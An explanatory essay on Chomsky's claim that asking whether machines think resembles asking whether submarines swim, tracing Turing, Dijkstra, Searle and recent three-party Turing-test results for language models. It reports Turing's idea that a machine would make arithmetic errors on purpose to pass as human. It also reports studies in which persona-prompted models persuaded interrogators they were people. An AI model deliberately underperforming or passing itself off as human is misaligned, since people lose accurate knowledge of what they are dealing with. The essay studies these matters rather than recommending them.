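# Noam Chomsky on Turing's imitation game and whether submarines swim

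## What did Turing ask, and where does the submarine comparison come from?

Noam Chomsky, the American linguist, holds that asking whether machines think is like asking whether submarines swim. Everybody knows how a submarine moves. Whether to call that swimming is a choice about how to use a word, and no discovery about the submarine could settle it. Chomsky put the view most fully in a four-page essay, *Turing on the "Imitation Game"* (2008), and in 2023 he applied the same remark to ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. The essay comments on Alan Turing, the English mathematician and computer pioneer, who in 1950 asked whether machines can think and then declined to answer. Other people had used the submarine comparison before the essay appeared, and not all of them meant the same thing by it.

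### The imitation game

Turing began *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* by considering how to define "machine" and "think". Defining them by ordinary use would mean finding out whether machines think by opinion poll, which he thought absurd. He replaced the question with one based on what the blog post *Chomsky's misreading of Turing and why* (2013) describes as a traditional parlour game.

Turing's imitation game is played by a man, a woman and an interrogator of either sex, who sits in a separate room and knows the other two only as X and Y. The interrogator asks them questions to work out which is the man and which is the woman. The man tries to cause a wrong answer, while the woman tries to help the interrogator. Her best strategy is probably to tell the truth, but saying that she is the woman doesn't help, since the man can say the same. Answers are typewritten, ideally sent by teleprinter,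 so that the players' voices don't give them away. Turing then asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often when a machine takes the man's part as when a man and a woman play. He proposed this question as a replacement for "Can machines think?"

Most readers take the new contest to be one between a machine and a person of whichever sex, and this is the version that people now call the Turing test. (A minority think the machine has to pass for a woman; Darren Abramson, reviewing the anthology *The Turing Test* in 2004, found the evidence against them convincing.)

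Typing hides the players' voices, and it also serves Turing's aim of separating intellectual capacities from physical ones. He saw no point in giving a thinking machine artificial skin, and he did not want to penalise it for doing badly in a beauty competition, any more than he would penalise a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. The questions may be about almost anything. In Turing's specimen exchange, the player declines to write a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, solves a small chess problem in fifteen seconds and, when told to add 34957 to 70764, waits half a minute before answering 105621. The correct sum is 105721. Turing explained later in the paper that a machine playing well would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose, because its aim is to pass for a person and accuracy would reveal that it was a machine.

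Losing the imitation game would not settle whether a machine can think, though winning was to count in its favour. Turing granted that a machine might do something that should be called thinking but is so different from what a person does that the machine would lose. He called this objection very strong, and replied only that it need not trouble anyone if engineers can build a machine that plays satisfactorily.

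Turing's question concerned imaginable digital computers, not the computers of 1950. He believed that in about fifty years programmers would be able to make a computer with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of a right identification after five minutes of questioning. That capacity was some six thousand times that of the machine then working at Manchester, which held about 165,000 binary digits. The 70 per cent figure is less demanding than it may sound, since an interrogator who tossed a coin would be right half the time.

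Turing's 30 per cent figure was also a forecast, though later writers treated it as a pass mark. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in *Philosophical Foundations*, a chapter of their textbook on artificial intelligence, count a program as passing if it fools the interrogator 30 per cent of the time. In an edition from the early 2000s, they reported that no program had come close against trained judges. Large language models have since made that report out of date. These are neural networks that learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and developers usually train them further to answer questions.

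Turing believed the original question, whether machines can think, was "too meaningless to deserve discussion". In the next sentence of the paper, he made a second forecast, that by the end of the century the use of words and educated opinion would have changed so much that people could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. The two sentences are hard to reconcile, because if the question means nothing, it is unclear what educated opinion would come to accept. Perhaps Turing expected the use of the words to change, so that "machines think" would acquire a settled meaning that it lacked in 1950. He never said why he thought the question meaningless, but the submarine comparison offers one possible reason.

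### Submarines, airplanes and robots

Edsger Dijkstra, a Dutch computer scientist who had just moved to the University of Texas, made the comparison in a keynote address at a conference in Austin in November 1984. The text, *The threats to computing science*, is also known by its manuscript number, EWD898. The comparison takes up only half a sentence. Dijkstra said that one could usually tell at a glance which country a piece of computing research came from. He thought local pressures shaped the young field too easily because its subject had never been clear, and he partly blamed its founders. John von Neumann had compared computers with brains in analogies that Dijkstra thought worthy of a medieval thinker. Turing had looked for criteria to settle whether machines can think, a question Dijkstra called "about as relevant as the question of whether Submarines Can Swim".

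Dijkstra gave no argument for the comparison, trusting the audience to see the point. By "relevant" he meant that computing science has no use for the question of whether machines can think. He did not say that the question has no answer, or that the answer is ours to choose. The rest of the talk treats a computer as a handy device for carrying out any mechanism that people can think of, and treats the hard part as thinking of mechanisms without getting lost in complexities of one's own making. A programmer lost in that way gains nothing from learning whether the machine thinks. The remark is arguably unfair to Turing, who had already replaced the question with one he considered clearer.

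In the 1990s Chomsky was making the comparison with airplanes and robots. The quotation site Quotewise has a passage, with no source named, in which he considers whether a computer is playing chess, doing long division or translating Chinese. He likens this to asking whether robots can murder or airplanes can fly. He adds that the same could be asked of people, since the "flight" of an Olympic long jumper is only an order of magnitude shorter than that of the champion chicken. He calls these "questions of decision, not fact", where the decision is whether to stretch a word metaphorically beyond its common use. *Chomsky's misreading of Turing and why* places the point about decision in Chomsky's 1996 collection *Powers and Prospects*, from page 37 onwards.

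The joke about the chicken contains most of the argument. We can measure how far the athlete and the chicken travel, but no particular distance marks where jumping becomes flying. Speakers say that the chicken flies and the athlete jumps, though they could have drawn the distinction elsewhere without getting any fact about chickens wrong.

A question about how to use a word can be serious even if it is settled by decision and not by measurement. If a factory robot killed a worker, engineers might establish exactly what the robot did, and we would still have to decide whether to call the killing murder. Because the word implies blame and punishment, extending it to robots would have consequences that saying airplanes fly did not.

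Nothing in Chomsky's essay shows that he took the submarine comparison from Dijkstra. Its five references are to Descartes, Locke, Priestley, Searle and Turing. Vehicles that move roughly as animals do are a fairly obvious comparison for machine thinking, and the two men could well have thought of it independently.

### How the comparison works

Russell and Norvig explain the comparison, which Dijkstra had left to his audience to work out. They call the question "Can machines think?" ill-defined and compare it with "Can machines fly?" and "Can machines swim?" Most people say that machines can fly, because airplanes do, but that they can't swim, because English speakers don't call it swimming when boats and submarines move through water. "Swim" has come to mean moving along in water by moving parts of the body, while "fly" has no such restriction. Neither answer makes any difference to the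 people who design airplanes and submarines or travel in them.

The best evidence, given in a footnote, is that the Russian equivalent of "swim" does apply to ships. A Russian and an English engineer could therefore agree on every detail of how a ship moves and still give opposite answers about whether it swims, because their languages use the word differently and not because they disagree about any fact about the ship.

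Once a word's meaning is settled, whether it applies is a question of fact. In the English sense of "swim", a mechanical fish that propels itself by flexing its tail has a good claim to swim and a submarine has none, and we can check this by looking. But speakers have to choose a sense first, and looking at vessels can't show that the Russian verb is the correct one. Russell and Norvig wrote that English speakers had not yet chosen a sense for "think", because thinking machines had been a practical possibility for only about fifty years. This is close to Turing's second forecast, but with a later date.

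Russell and Norvig do not treat every question of this kind as arbitrary, however. When a chemist first made urea artificially, other chemists accepted it as real urea because it had the right physical properties. An artificial Picasso is not a Picasso however good it looks, because it matters who painted it. Which standard applies seems to them to be a matter of convention, and they find no convention for artificial minds. The philosopher John Searle remarked that a computer simulation of a storm leaves nobody wet, and they answer that most people are happy to call a simulated game of chess a game of chess. Whether thinking is more like the storm or the chess depends, they say, on one's theory of mental states. This is a larger concession than it looks, because a theory of mental states may be true or false, and if the answer depends on one, then more than English usage is involved. Chomsky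 makes no such exception, even for chess, which he listed among the activities that are a matter for decision.

### The essay and its dates

In his essay on Turing, Chomsky calls it idle to debate whether submarines swim or space shuttles fly. Writers usually cite the essay as a 2008 work from *Parsing the Turing Test*, which Robert Epstein, Gary Roberts and Grace Beber edited for Springer, but it is older. Larry Smith (2005), reviewing Stuart Shieber's 2004 MIT Press anthology *The Turing Test*, described its final chapter as an essay by Chomsky appearing in print for the first time. In Smith's summary, Chomsky calls the debate idle and quotes Wittgenstein on what we can say thinks, as he does in the Springer text. Abramson listed the chapter as four pages long, with a copyright date of 2002.

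Abramson also quoted several sentences from page 319 of the anthology. They match page 105 of the Springer volume almost word for word, so it is the same essay. Abramson had complained that the writing seemed hasty and that the grammar left unclear what "seems important" in one sentence and what "does not seem obvious" in another. In the Springer printing, the first phrase plainly refers to questions about the brain, and the second to Turing's supposition about research strategy. Chomsky or an editor had clarified both sentences, whether or not because of the review.

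The date of the Springer book has also caused some confusion. The book is usually cited as 2008, but Epstein dated the introduction to late 2007, and the chapter after Chomsky's carries a 2009 copyright notice. Chomsky's chapter has his name but no year.

Judging by the copyright date, Chomsky had written the essay by 2002, two decades before ChatGPT. No computer could yet sustain an open conversation, so Chomsky was not explaining away an impressive machine. Even in 2007, Epstein thought that conversational programs had, by some measures, made relatively little progress since ELIZA, a simple program of the 1960s.

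### What the comparison is for

Everyone who uses the comparison wants to set aside the question of whether machines can think, but their aims differ. Dijkstra wanted computing scientists to design mechanisms simple enough for people to understand. Russell and Norvig want programs that behave intelligently, and do not mind whether others call that intelligence real or simulated. All three focus on what machines can do and how to build them.

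Chomsky says he has no objection to building better machines, but he considers what a machine might reveal about people a more complex matter. He describes a machine as "a kind of theory", to be judged by whether its procedure gives any insight into how human beings understand English or play chess. This separates two questions that are easily confused. The attribution question is whether a word such as "thinks" or "understands" applies to a machine, which Chomsky compares to the question about submarines. The explanatory question is whether a program shows how people do the same task, which he regards as an ordinary scientific question that could be answered either way. A chess program that beats every grandmaster might satisfy Russell and Norvig completely, but Chomsky would still want to know whether it had taught anyone how a grandmaster finds a move.

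## What does Chomsky's essay argue?

Chomsky opens with Turing's hope that the imitation game would encourage engineers to build better machines and teach us something about human intelligence in the process. He thinks both aims are worthwhile and sees no reason for anyone still to doubt that, but he doubts that the game is a good way to pursue them. The essay is so short that he states most steps of his argument without defending them, and readers have to supply some of the connections.

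### Why the question is idle

Chomsky suggests that Turing called the question "Can machines think?" meaningless perhaps because he agreed with the Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein that we say only of "a human being and what is like one" that it thinks. The remark comes from section 360 of Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), which appeared three years after Turing's paper. In that section, an imagined speaker protests that a machine surely can't think. Wittgenstein replies that this isn't an empirical statement and tells the reader to look at the word "think" as a tool.

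Chomsky adopts the comparison of a word to a tool. English speakers already have the word "think", and he argues that clarifying its use further won't produce better machines or more knowledge of people. Speakers may switch to a different tool, as Turing expected them to within fifty years, but Chomsky sees no empirical or conceptual issue in whether they do.

A few pages earlier, Wittgenstein mocks the idea that we could learn what "think" means by watching ourselves while we think. That would be like someone who didn't know chess trying to work out the meaning of "mate" by staring at the last move of a game. The rules make the move a mate, and nobody can see the rules by looking at the move. Similarly, examining a computer more closely doesn't help if we lack a settled use for "think".

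In the Springer printing, Chomsky has Wittgenstein claim that we "can only say" this of human beings and what is like them. Smith, reviewing the 2004 printing, quoted the words as "We only say", which matches the standard English translation. Chomsky's argument requires only a report of what speakers do, but "can" makes the sentence sound like a prohibition, and a reader might suppose that he thinks it an error to say that machines think.

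Chomsky turns next to submarines and space shuttles, then to less familiar examples. He thinks it equally idle to ask whether our legs take a walk, whether a brain can plan a holiday, or whether a robot could commit murder, behave honorably or feel anxious about the future. He chose legs and brains because they are not machines. When a woman walks to the shops, her legs do all the moving, yet we say that she took the walk, and nobody would study her legs to find out whether we were wrong. The brain example is harder to accept, because people who would laugh at the one about legs will often say that a brain decides or remembers. Chomsky treats the two alike. We attribute such actions and states to persons, or to whatever we regard as similar enough to persons.

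He then cites the English philosopher John Locke, who wrote in 1690 that "person" is "a forensic term, appropriating actions and their merit". "Forensic" here means legal. To call someone a person in Locke's sense is to treat them as answerable for an action, and Locke used the word only for intelligent agents who can be subject to a law and can be happy or miserable. A physiologist can identify which muscles contracted during the walk but has no instrument to detect whose walk it was.

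Locke's point fits murder and acting honorably, which involve holding somebody to account, better than understanding English and playing chess, which hardly do. We readily say that a small child understands us long before we would hold the child responsible for much. For those last two examples, Chomsky has to rely on Wittgenstein's phrase "what is like one". This raises a difficulty, because how far a machine resembles a person is partly a matter of fact, and only the question of how much resemblance is enough looks like a matter of decision.

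Chomsky concludes that it would be a confusion to look for "empirical evidence" that brains or machines understand English or play chess, for instance by setting a standard of performance. He calls this a fair rendition of Turing's view. Others, including the philosopher Daniel Dennett, have read Turing differently. In his foreword to the volume containing Chomsky's essay, Dennett writes that Turing wanted to stop a muddled conversation with a test so demanding that anything that passed it would surely be a thinker.

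William Rapaport (2005), reviewing Shieber's anthology in *Computational Linguistics*, wrote that Chomsky makes essentially the same point as Dennett. According to Dennett, Turing did not care what thinking is, and wanted to find behaviour that everybody would agree to call thinking and then build machines that produce it. Chomsky and Dennett agree that Turing had no interest in defining thinking. But on Dennett's reading, Turing still needs behaviour that counts as thinking, whereas Chomsky denies that behaviour could be evidence for or against it.

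Chomsky does not say in the essay that machines cannot think. He thinks people who claim that no machine will ever think make the same mistake as people who claim that one already does. He also doesn't favour living tissue over silicon, since he treats brains the same way as machines.

Smith liked the essay but regretted that Chomsky dismissed the question altogether. Smith argued that people have a capacity to recognise thinking and that cognitive psychology ought to explain it. Chomsky could agree, since he remarks in parentheses that Turing conceived the study of common usage "much too narrowly", which suggests that he saw room for a serious study of how people apply the word "think". However, such a study would produce facts about speakers rather than about machines.

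### Long division in a locked room

Chomsky treats the explanatory question separately and points out that scientists often use simulation to understand things. He admits that the criteria for judging a machine as a theory are obscure, but says they are no more obscure than elsewhere in science.

Suppose two programs divide 1,204 by 7. One works digit by digit, as children learn at school, and the other subtracts 7 repeatedly and counts the subtractions. Both print 172, so a questioner who saw only the answers could not tell them apart. But as theories of how people divide, they predict different timings. When an answer is ten times as large, the subtracting program needs ten times as many steps, while the school method needs only one more round. A psychologist could soon rule out one of them by timing people as they divide. Imitating people's answers may therefore help explain how people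 reach them, or it may be irrelevant to that question, and the imitation alone doesn't show which.

Chomsky's own example adapts the Chinese room, a thought experiment that Searle published in 1980. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with English instructions for handling Chinese characters. The person receives notes in Chinese, follows the instructions to match shapes, and produces replies that read like a fluent speaker's, all without understanding a word. Searle concluded that running a program cannot be enough for understanding, since a computer running one does nothing more than this. According to Rapaport, Shieber takes what Searle finds missing to be intentionality, the capacity of thoughts to be about something. Many defenders of thinking machines reply that the whole room, of which the person is only one part, understands Chinese.

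Chomsky replaces Chinese with arithmetic. Jones, who stands for any human thinker, follows instructions that mean nothing to him. An experimenter interprets the input marks as a division problem and the output marks as the answer. We wouldn't say that Jones is doing long division, because he doesn't know the marks stand for numbers. Chomsky thinks it isn't meaningful to ask whether "the complex including Jones" is doing long division, so the question has no answer.

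Changing the task helps the argument because Jones knows how to divide. The instructions may follow the same method he consciously uses with a pencil. If so, they correctly describe how he divides, even though we would not say he is dividing when he follows them in the room. We therefore can't judge whether the procedure is the right one by whether we would call it dividing.

In a second room, for writing, Jones mechanically converts coded sounds into marks that an observer reads as letters. The instructions might closely match what his own hearing, language and muscles do when he takes dictation. He is no more aware of those processes in ordinary life than he is of what the instructions mean in the room. If his failure to understand the steps proved that they were the wrong steps, it would also prove that his brain uses the wrong steps when he takes dictation.

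On Chomsky's account, defenders of thinking machines cannot infer from the Chinese room's fluent replies that the room understands, nor can Searle infer from the person's ignorance of Chinese that all programs lack understanding. Chomsky mainly objects to a further inference, from what we would or wouldn't say about machines to whether Jones's brain uses computational procedures for seeing, moving or understanding English, a question that has to be settled by research on brains.

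Searle has a reply that Chomsky does not consider. The person's ignorance of Chinese is hardly a matter of how we choose to use a word. They could tell us about it, and could contrast the meaningless characters with the English instructions, which they read with ease. Chomsky can grant all of this, because "understands" has a settled use for people. But he has to resist applying the word to the room or to a computer, whether to say that it understands or that it does not. If "understands" really does work like "swims", Searle's observation about the person stands, but the conclusion he wanted to draw from it does not follow. Searle would not accept that comparison, and the essay gives no separate argument for it.

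Evidence about brains matters to Chomsky because he wants a theory of the mind to take account of biology. In *Linguistics and Brain Science*, Chomsky (2000) discusses the view, as described by the philosopher Ned Block, that the mind is a kind of program. On this view, it makes no difference to cognitive science whether the program runs in grey matter, in switches or in an arrangement of cats and mice, and the best theory of mind would cover people and any machines that performed as people do. Chomsky objects that nobody wanted a theory of chemistry that also covered worlds with different physical laws but similar-looking phenomena. If biologists found that cells could carry out one version of a linguistic procedure but not another, a linguist should want to know, but someone who held the view Block describes would have to call the discovery irrelevant.

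Chomsky argues that we learn nothing about how people think from a win in the imitation game by itself, though it might still stimulate useful research. But Turing said little about why this game should be a better route than others, and Chomsky doesn't find it obvious, "apart from some cultural peculiarities" that he doesn't name. One of Abramson's guesses about this phrase was that faith in the game is itself a cultural peculiarity, which scientists from elsewhere might not share. The clearer wording of the Springer printing supports that guess.

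### Descartes, Newton and a mechanical duck

In the last part of the essay, Chomsky discusses where Turing's idea came from. In the seventeenth century, followers of the mechanical philosophy believed that matter is inert and that one body acts on another only by touching it. The French philosopher René Descartes tried to explain nature this way, including much of human perception and movement. He made an exception for the mind, especially free will, which he thought was most striking in ordinary conversation. People keep saying new things that suit the occasion, though nothing seems to force them to say those things.

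Descartes's exception made it hard to know whether other people have minds, since a creature that looks and moves as I do might be an elaborate piece of clockwork. Descartes's followers, the Cartesians, proposed experiments to find out, most of them involving language. I would test whether the creature expresses and interprets new thoughts coherently and appropriately, as I would. If it passed the hardest tests I could devise, it would be "unreasonable" to doubt that it has a mind like mine.

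Chomsky says only that Turing's game is reminiscent of these tests, but the connection may be closer. According to the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*'s entry on the Turing test, Abramson published archival evidence in 2011 that Turing knew of Descartes's language test when he wrote his paper. The entry also mentions a 1668 forerunner by the Cartesian Géraud de Cordemoy.

Abramson had suggested in his review that Descartes and Turing might have agreed that passing such a test is enough to show intelligence, and disagreed only about whether a machine could pass. Chomsky sees a deeper difference. He regards the Cartesian tests as ordinary science, like testing for acid with litmus paper. The Cartesians had a theory of what mechanism could do, so behaviour beyond its limits would be evidence of something real that no mechanism had. Turing set no such limit, so a machine's success in his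 game could not reveal a mind in the Cartesian sense.

The Cartesian project collapsed when Isaac Newton found that bodies attract one another without touching, which meant that the mechanical philosophy could not explain even why a stone falls. *Linguistics and Brain Science* covers this episode at greater length. Leading scientists accused Newton of bringing back the "occult qualities" that the new science had promised to abolish. Newton agreed that his result was absurd and spent the rest of his life looking for a way around it. As Chomsky tells it, Newton refuted Descartes's belief in two substances by showing that one of them, body, did not exist. The mind survived, but there was no longer a clear idea of matter to contrast it with. It was therefore impossible to design a test for behaviour that exceeded the powers of matter, because nobody could say in advance what those powers were.

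The English chemist Joseph Priestley drew what Chomsky considers the natural conclusion, that if matter can attract at a distance, we have no good reason to deny that it can think when suitably organised. Priestley wrote in 1777 that human thought is a property of the brain, and results from a particular organisation as necessarily as sound results from a disturbance of the air. Chomsky accepts the conclusion but words it more cautiously, saying that people think and their brains provide the mechanisms. He adds that we make a great leap when we use words that apply to people for parts of people, and then for other objects.

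Chomsky's last example is the duck that Jacques de Vaucanson, a French inventor, built in the 1730s. It appeared to eat grain, digest it and excrete the remains. Chomsky says that Vaucanson wanted to learn about living things by modelling them, not to fool anyone into believing that the duck digested its food, and that Turing's intentions seem similar. Rapaport, summarising Shieber, counts the duck among attempts to answer Descartes by building a machine indistinguishable from a living creature in the relevant respects.

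Vaucanson's duck is a very awkward example for Chomsky because it did not digest anything. The grain stopped in one compartment, and the droppings came out of another that the operator had filled beforehand. Vaucanson was seriously interested in modelling living bodies, but in this respect the duck was a fake. It is better evidence for Chomsky's earlier point than for the one he meant it to support, since spectators saw food go in and droppings come out, as with a real duck, and learned nothing about digestion.

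### If matter can think, which matter does?

Priestley's conclusion seems to reopen the question that Chomsky had closed. Attraction is a property of matter, and physicists can find out which bodies have it and how strongly. If thinking is a property of organised matter, alongside attraction and repulsion, then we should be able to ask which matter has it. A computer is highly organised matter, so it is unclear why the question should be idle when we ask it about one.

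The essay allows an answer that Chomsky doesn't spell out, which is that everyday words and scientific terms serve different purposes, and "think" in "Can machines think?" is an everyday word. He is more explicit in *Linguistics and Brain Science*, where he observes that nobody expects the ordinary notions of energy, liquid or life to play much part in science. A parent who complains that a child has too much energy isn't making a claim about joules, so a physicist's measurements wouldn't prove the parent wrong.

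Chomsky treats the word "language" the same way. In ordinary English, we say that a four-year-old is learning English but has not got there yet, and we have no name for what the child has already acquired. A linguist who wants to study it has to introduce a technical notion. For Chomsky, this is the state that the child's language faculty has reached. The linguist can then ask factual questions about that state, but whether the child "really knows English" is not one of them.

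If we treat "thinking" in the same way, the strain largely disappears. "People think, and their brains make it possible" describes people in everyday words. How a brain's organisation makes thinking possible is a scientific question, and a science that answered it would use its own terms. Given those terms, whether a particular machine has the same organisation would be a question of fact. Chomsky doesn't say this in the essay, but nothing in it rules it out. However, the science hardly exists. Priestley could not explain how thought arises from the brain, and Chomsky thinks we are not much better off two centuries later. He recommends the advice of Joseph Black, an eighteenth-century chemist, who proposed accepting chemical affinity as a first principle and leaving its explanation until chemists had established enough about its laws.

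This answer depends on everyday words staying separate from scientific terms, and they do not always do so. "Acid" began as a word for what tastes sour, but chemists adopted it, and people now accept laboratory tests for whether a liquid is an acid, even if nobody would taste it. Chomsky's comparison with litmus paper relies on a word with this history. He sees no reason to suppose that common words such as "learning" and "belief" will find a place in a science of the mind. He may well be right, but this is a forecast about a science that has barely begun. If "think" acquired a scientific meaning that the public accepted, as "acid" did, he could still say that English speakers had merely decided to follow the scientists. But they would have had a good reason to, and people could then find out in a laboratory whether a given machine thinks.

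## What does the comparison imply for claims that language models think?

In 2023 Samuel Marusca, host of the podcast Practical Wisdom, read Turing's forecast aloud to Chomsky and asked whether ChatGPT's abilities were a form of thinking or whether this was only a problem of definition. In the podcast's *ChatGPT, Universal Grammar and the Human Mind*, Chomsky said that such programs scan huge amounts of data for statistical regularities that allow a fair guess at the next word. He said that asking whether this is thinking is like asking whether submarines swim, and that anyone who wants to call it swimming may do so.

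Chomsky's answer to a question about Searle's Chinese room bears on the attribution question. He said that "think" is a word for what people do, that we may stretch it to things that are sort of like people, and that this is "essentially terminology". A later remark, made while discussing data and evidence, bears on the explanatory question. He said that current AI can simulate things but that "simulation is not explanation".

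When Chomsky spoke with Marusca, he was talking about the chatbots of 2023, which had not yet passed a three-party Turing test or proved a famous conjecture. They must have spoken after 8 March that year, because Marusca called Chomsky's *New York Times* article of that date recent and mentioned that a book from 1923 was a hundred years old.

The remark about simulation sounds harsher than Chomsky's essay on Turing, which said that scientists often learn from simulations. What he told Marusca helps to reconcile the two. He said a program is a strange kind of theory because it won't run until somebody has answered every question, whereas physicists leave many questions open. A programmer who doesn't know an answer has to put in an arbitrary one. A simulation may therefore match what people do because of its arbitrary parts, and it explains something only if we can tell those parts from the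 theory. That is hard with a large language model, because nobody wrote down its billions of parameters as hypotheses about people.

Chomsky could imagine a program that would explain human intelligence, or even consciousness. He saw nothing magical in running such a theory on a computer, but judged that current approaches were nowhere near it.

### Three claims in one sentence

If someone says that a chatbot "understands English", we can ask what that might mean for the sentences "John is too stubborn to talk to Bill" and "John is too stubborn to talk to". In the first, John won't talk to Bill, while in the second, other people can't talk to John. English speakers hear the difference at once, though few could say what causes it.

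The speaker may be making an attribution claim, that "understands" is the right word for the model. The claim may instead be about performance, that the model does well at English tasks, such as correctly interpreting both sentences and a hundred others like them. Or it may be explanatory, that whatever leads the model to the correct interpretation resembles what happens in a person who hears the sentence.

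The submarine comparison implies that only the attribution claim, that language models think, lacks factual content. A performance claim, about what a model can do, is like saying that a submarine can travel at twenty knots, which we can measure. An explanatory claim, that a model shows how people think, is like saying that a submarine shows how fish swim. That is false, as we know from studying fish.

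People often use words like "think" and "understand" to make claims about how well a language model performs. A teacher who complains that a chatbot doesn't really understand fractions probably expects it to fail when somebody rewords the problem. The teacher could make the same prediction without the word "understand".

The explanatory claim should also be divided into a claim about how children learn a language and one about how adults interpret sentences, which Chomsky does not do in the interview. Marusca asked how the little data that a child needs squares with the vast amount that ChatGPT needs, and Chomsky replied that the difference simply shows the programs to be irrelevant. A child of two or three has mastered the essentials of a language from very sparse data. This is a good reason to doubt that training a large language model shows how children learn English, but a much weaker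 reason to doubt that the trained model could show how adults interpret a sentence. Two people may do long division in the same way even if one learned it in a week and the other took a year. To find out whether the model interprets sentences as adults do, researchers would have to compare what happens in the network with what happens in speakers, not just how much data each learned from.

### Chomsky's own denials

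Chomsky's essay implies that claiming "language models do not think" is as pointless as claiming "language models think", so people who quote the comparison to argue that chatbots don't think have misunderstood it.

Chomsky's best-known statement about chatbots is hard to reconcile with this. In *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023) denied that the programs have "true intelligence". Someone who considers it pointless to argue over "think" should not need to argue over "intelligence" either, and Chomsky told Marusca that all the talk about sentience and intelligence was beside the point.

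The three men can be read charitably, because they explain what they mean by "true intelligence." It includes the ability to say what could and could not be the case. A person who lets go of an apple may predict that it will fall. To explain the fall, the person has to add something like "It would not have fallen but for the force of gravity." On this reading, "true intelligence" is a technical term, as "language" is in Chomsky's linguistics, and whether a program has it is a question of fact. But then the three men would have to accept that any program that met the definition had true intelligence. And most newspaper readers will have taken the phrase in its everyday sense.

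Several of their claims are explanatory and could be true even if everybody agreed to say that chatbots think. They say that a child builds a grammar from minuscule data while the programs take in hundreds of terabytes, and that the programs differ profoundly from people in how they reason and use language. They also say that the programs learn human languages no more easily than languages no human could acquire. In Mirfakhraie's *ChatGPT and human intelligence* (2023), an interview by email, Chomsky concluded from this that such systems cannot even in principle shed light on how people acquire language. Experimenters can test the premise by inventing languages that break the rules of human grammar and checking whether models learn them less easily than human ones, so the conclusion depends on the results of such tests.

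Other claims are about performance and can go out of date. Chomsky and colleagues wrote that a program may well take "John is too stubborn to talk to" to mean that John won't talk to anyone, by analogy with "John ate", which means that John ate something. Anyone can test a current model on this sentence. A wrong answer would count against the model as a theory of how people understand English, but a right answer, like a correct answer in long division, would do little to support it.

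In "The False Promise of ChatGPT", Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull infer from the differences between programs and people that the programs have "ineradicable defects". This doesn't follow, because a submarine differs profoundly from a fish and can still travel faster than most fish.

Noam Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull also call ChatGPT unintelligent, and that verdict does not hold up under the comparison with submarines. Watumull asked ChatGPT whether it would be moral to make Mars habitable. It listed arguments on both sides, declined to choose, and wrote that as an AI it had no moral beliefs. The three men attributed this to "the moral indifference born of unintelligence". ChatGPT's refusal to choose is a fact about its answers, but "unintelligence" is either a choice of word or an explanation. As an explanation, it competes with another they give, that ChatGPT's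 programmers had restricted what it could contribute to controversial discussions.

### Programs that pass for people

Language models can do well at the imitation game. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had interrogators exchange typed messages with a person and a program at the same time, on a split screen. After at most five minutes, the interrogator had to pick the human. The participants, 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited online, took turns as interrogator and human witness, and the analysis covers 1,023 games.

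Two of the models played under two sets of instructions. The first gave some background about the game and told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human. The second added the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Jones and Bergen also included ELIZA, the rule-based chatbot of the 1960s, to check that interrogators were paying attention. Because critics might think five-minute games were too short, they then ran 396 fifteen-minute games with 205 new participants. They used GPT-5 for these because OpenAI had by then withdrawn GPT-4.5.

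| System | Persona? | Judged human, 5-minute games | Judged human, 15-minute games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | yes | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 | yes | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | yes | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | no | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5 | no | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | no | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | no | 21% | – |

Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human more often than they picked the real people it played against. Turing had forecast that interrogators would be right no more than 70 per cent of the time. Against GPT-4.5 they were right 27 per cent of the time when it had the persona and 64 per cent when it did not, so both results were within his forecast.

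A smaller experiment in Finnish had a similar result. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) expected judges to identify ChatGPT 5.2 because models are trained on far less Finnish than English and everyday Finnish differs markedly from the written language. Of 36 judges, 17 chose correctly, 16 chose wrongly and 3 were undecided. With so few games, the experiment could have missed a moderate ability to spot the program. Judges who relied on language were wrong more often than right, mostly because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author.

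The Finnish model also wrote its own role from the game description given to the human players. Benjamin Bergen had suggested in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that models can appear humanlike but may be less able to work out how to do so, but this newer model seems to have needed less help.

For Chomsky, passing the test would establish a claim about performance but not answer the explanatory question, because the interrogator sees only the answers. The experiment supports this argument better than he did. GPT-4.5 was the same trained network with and without the persona, yet interrogators took it for human twice as often with it. A paragraph describing a shy teenager is unlikely to have made the network work twice as much like a human brain. ELIZA, which nobody proposes as a theory of conversation, did about as well as GPT-4o. The human witnesses were certainly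 thinking the way people think, yet they lost to GPT-4.5 almost three times in four.

Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human being. If so, the people we learn about from the test are the interrogators. They made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent, whereas Turing in 1950 had imagined them asking about chess and arithmetic. They also tended to be right when they took ignorance as a sign that a witness was human. These findings describe how people now tell humans from machines, and they belong to the study of common usage that Chomsky thought Turing had conceived too narrowly.

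### A proof with nothing to imitate

Mathematics is a harder test for Chomsky's position than the imitation game. A program can win the game by matching what the judge expects, but a proof has to be correct regardless of what people think of it.

On 23 November 2026 Anthropic released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s, and OpenAI released another later the same day. The conjecture concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. If the top row is *a*, *b* and the bottom row is *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Both formulas extend to larger tables, where the number of products soon becomes enormous. The determinant has a shortcut that keeps the number of additions and multiplications below some fixed power of the table's width *n*. VP ≠ VNP implies that the permanent has no such shortcut. Computational Complexity's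 *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports Anthropic's result that the number of steps must grow at least as fast as 2 to the power *c*(log *n*)^(4/3), for some positive constant *c*, which eventually exceeds every fixed power of *n*. Both proofs have versions for Lean, a program that checks each step.

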